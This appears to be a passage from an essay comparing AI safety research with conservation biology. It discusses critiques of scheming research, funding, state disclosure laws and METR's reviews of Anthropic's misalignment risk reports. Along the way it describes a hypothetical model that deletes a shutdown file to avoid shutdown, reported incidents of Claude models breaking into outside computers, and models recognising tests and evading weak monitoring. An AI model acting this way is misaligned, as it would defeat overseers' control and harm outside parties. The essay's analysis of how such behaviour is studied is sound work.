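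This record weakens the case for dismissing warnings on the grounds that the technology is far off, but it does not confirm the warnings. A biologist who underestimated how fast loggers would clear a forest could still have overestimated how many species the clearing would wipe out. AI safety's equivalent of the species–area relationship would be a tested rule connecting a model's abilities with the harm it does, and no such rule exists.

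Sceptics have the same difficulty. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, wrote that humanity's death was not coming and that everyone who said it was coming was "selling you something". Simon also questioned forecasters' motives, but he could compare their forecasts with recorded extinctions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more developed alternative, regarding AI as a "normal technology". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that a middle ground between their view and forecasts of rapid upheaval is hard to find. Biologists who disagreed about extinction rates could narrow their differences by surveying more insects, but more tests of today's models will do less to settle a dispute about models that do not exist yet.

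### The lesson from signing apes

In the 1970s researchers taught chimpanzees to use signs and credited them with more language than later analysis supported. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) saw a risk of the same mistake in research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In a passage quoted by Transformer, they wrote that most AI safety researchers are "motivated by genuine concern", and that such people may be prone to read too much into signs of rogue behaviour. They added that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping group of authors who already thought very powerful AI was near.

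Lackey's supporters made the same objection about bias to mission-driven ecology, and in both fields good controls answer it better than a change of motive would. Suppose researchers tell a model that they are about to shut it down, and in 12 of 100 trials it deletes the file that would carry out the shutdown. That looks like self-preservation, but if the model deletes a similar file in 11 of 100 trials when nobody has mentioned a shutdown, it is probably just careless with files. The barred owl experiment was convincing because it included this kind of comparison.

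The journalist Sigal Samuel explained in Vox that Summerfield's group wanted more rigour because they took the danger seriously. Hobbhahn's point about speed partly answers the complaint about a closed community, since colleagues who know one another can check a result within days. But it does not answer the complaint about bias, because those colleagues may share the same expectations.

Real incidents are less open to the objection that researchers designed the scene to reveal a scheming machine. No researcher had done so when Claude models broke into outside computers, but the incidents still needed interpretation. Anthropic told Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from this, according to criticisms collected in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. An ambiguous transcript may look like evidence of a hidden goal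 to a worried researcher and of a configuration error to a company with a product to sell.

### Donors and developers

A few donors provide much of the money for AI safety research outside AI companies. The largest that the magazine Transformer describes is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism and is also Transformer's main funder. Between January 2024 and the time of the article, Coefficient Giving gave more than $205 million to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Federal agencies fund much of the research in conservation biology, but Transformer reports that they have little interest in funding research on aligning AI with human values. An AI safety researcher whom the main donors turn down therefore has fewer other sources of funding.

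Donors may influence which methods become popular, as they did with biodiversity hotspots. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the inner workings of models "misguided" and attributed it to the leaders of Anthropic and associated grant-makers. Saphra and a co-author, Sarah Wiegreffe, gave a more lighthearted explanation: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Nobody quoted in the article gives a count of who paid for which papers. Researchers could produce one by reading the acknowledgements, as Bakker's team did for *Conservation Biology*, at least for papers that have them.

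AI safety's other main source of money is AI developers, who pay for a large share of the research on whether their own products are safe. Conservation biology has no close parallel. The timber industry hired owl biologists, but it did not employ most of the people who studied owls. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this influenced "what projects people are even willing to take on". A former OpenAI researcher also said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

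These are two anonymous remarks about one company, and Anthropic's report on its four incidents shows that developers do publish embarrassing results. It is also hard to predict whether a developer's interests will lead it to play down risks or emphasise them. A conservation organisation generally raises more money if a species is in danger, but an AI company may want to hide a particular fault while advertising how powerful, and even how dangerous, its technology is. Transformer calls such advertising "safety-washing", because the company then presents itself as the responsible builder.

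Control over access may matter more than money. Conservation groups could keep critics out of their field stations, but Chapin gave no example of this. In AI, outsiders can use the models that companies sell, but they cannot examine unreleased models, training methods or internal records without permission. Krueger said many researchers therefore feel they have to work in industry, although some employees have little more access than academics.

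### Laws that require disclosure

The spotted owl's defenders won because Congress had given federal agencies duties that depended on biology. Citizens could invoke those duties with a petition or a lawsuit.

The first American state laws on advanced AI work differently. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, compares two of them:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
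|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Developers publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |

California's law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's law will cover large developers with annual revenue above $500 million and allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue. Both laws require developers to disclose what they are doing about risk. Neither requires officials to achieve a real-world result, as the viability rule does, or provides for a petition like the one that forced the government to decide about the owl.

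It is unclear what such a rule for AI would measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that there are no settled methods for telling whether a powerful system might undermine human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of this danger "nascent" and thinks that companies' claims are too vague to verify. On this view, disclosure is a sensible first step, because people need shared evidence before they can write standards.

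The owl cases suggest that legislators need not wait for exact numbers before passing a stronger law. Lande's figures were uncertain, but Judge Zilly only had to decide whether officials had explained their decision rationally. A legislature could require a rational explanation from officials who allow a company to release an AI model. It would first have to give an agency the job of making that decision and the staff to do it.

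Developers also help write the rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz that the company had played a key part in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than passed. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, pointed to a later draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress and that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. Timber companies lobbied too, but members of Congress could ask the Forest Service's own biologists for a second opinion.

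### METR's review of Anthropic

Without a court or regulator to test their claims, some developers have invited outside reviewers. METR has examined several of Anthropic's reports, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial assessment it carried out with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from models automating research was very low, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this.

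Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out its case on misalignment as a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The report lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. It also includes a review by Claude, which is not an independent reviewer.

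Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

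This resembles the outside review of Mark Shaffer's work on the owl, in which Soulé and two others accepted the conclusion but criticised the analysis. METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If the models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance will no longer hold once they become more capable, and a reader who saw only the word "low" would not know this.

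The review's conditions were much weaker than a lawsuit's. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. It removed nothing, and METR made small changes in response to the company's comments but changed none of its conclusions. In the owl case, by contrast, the Fish and Wildlife Service could not have vetoed the report by Congress's investigators.

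SE Gyges (2026) had argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. The October review is some evidence against the charge of favouritism, since a friendly reviewer would probably not have called the report far from adequate. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can only publish its opinion and depends on Anthropic for access, whereas Zilly could order the government to reconsider its decision on the owl.

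Anthropic then gave METR much more of that access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a METR team would be able to see information much as employees do, and that evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

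The greater access came with limits on disclosure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions and say that evidence was missing, and it listed the important items it could and could not discuss.

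Anthropic's reason may be good, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could increase the danger that the review was meant to assess. Conservation biologists occasionally face a milder version of this problem, when a map of a rare orchid would help thieves find it. But Cotra had argued that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and reach their own view. They could not do that here, and have to take much of METR's conclusion about Anthropic on trust. By contrast, when Jack Ward Thomas's committee planned reserves for the owl, the timber industry could watch its meetings and dispute its data.
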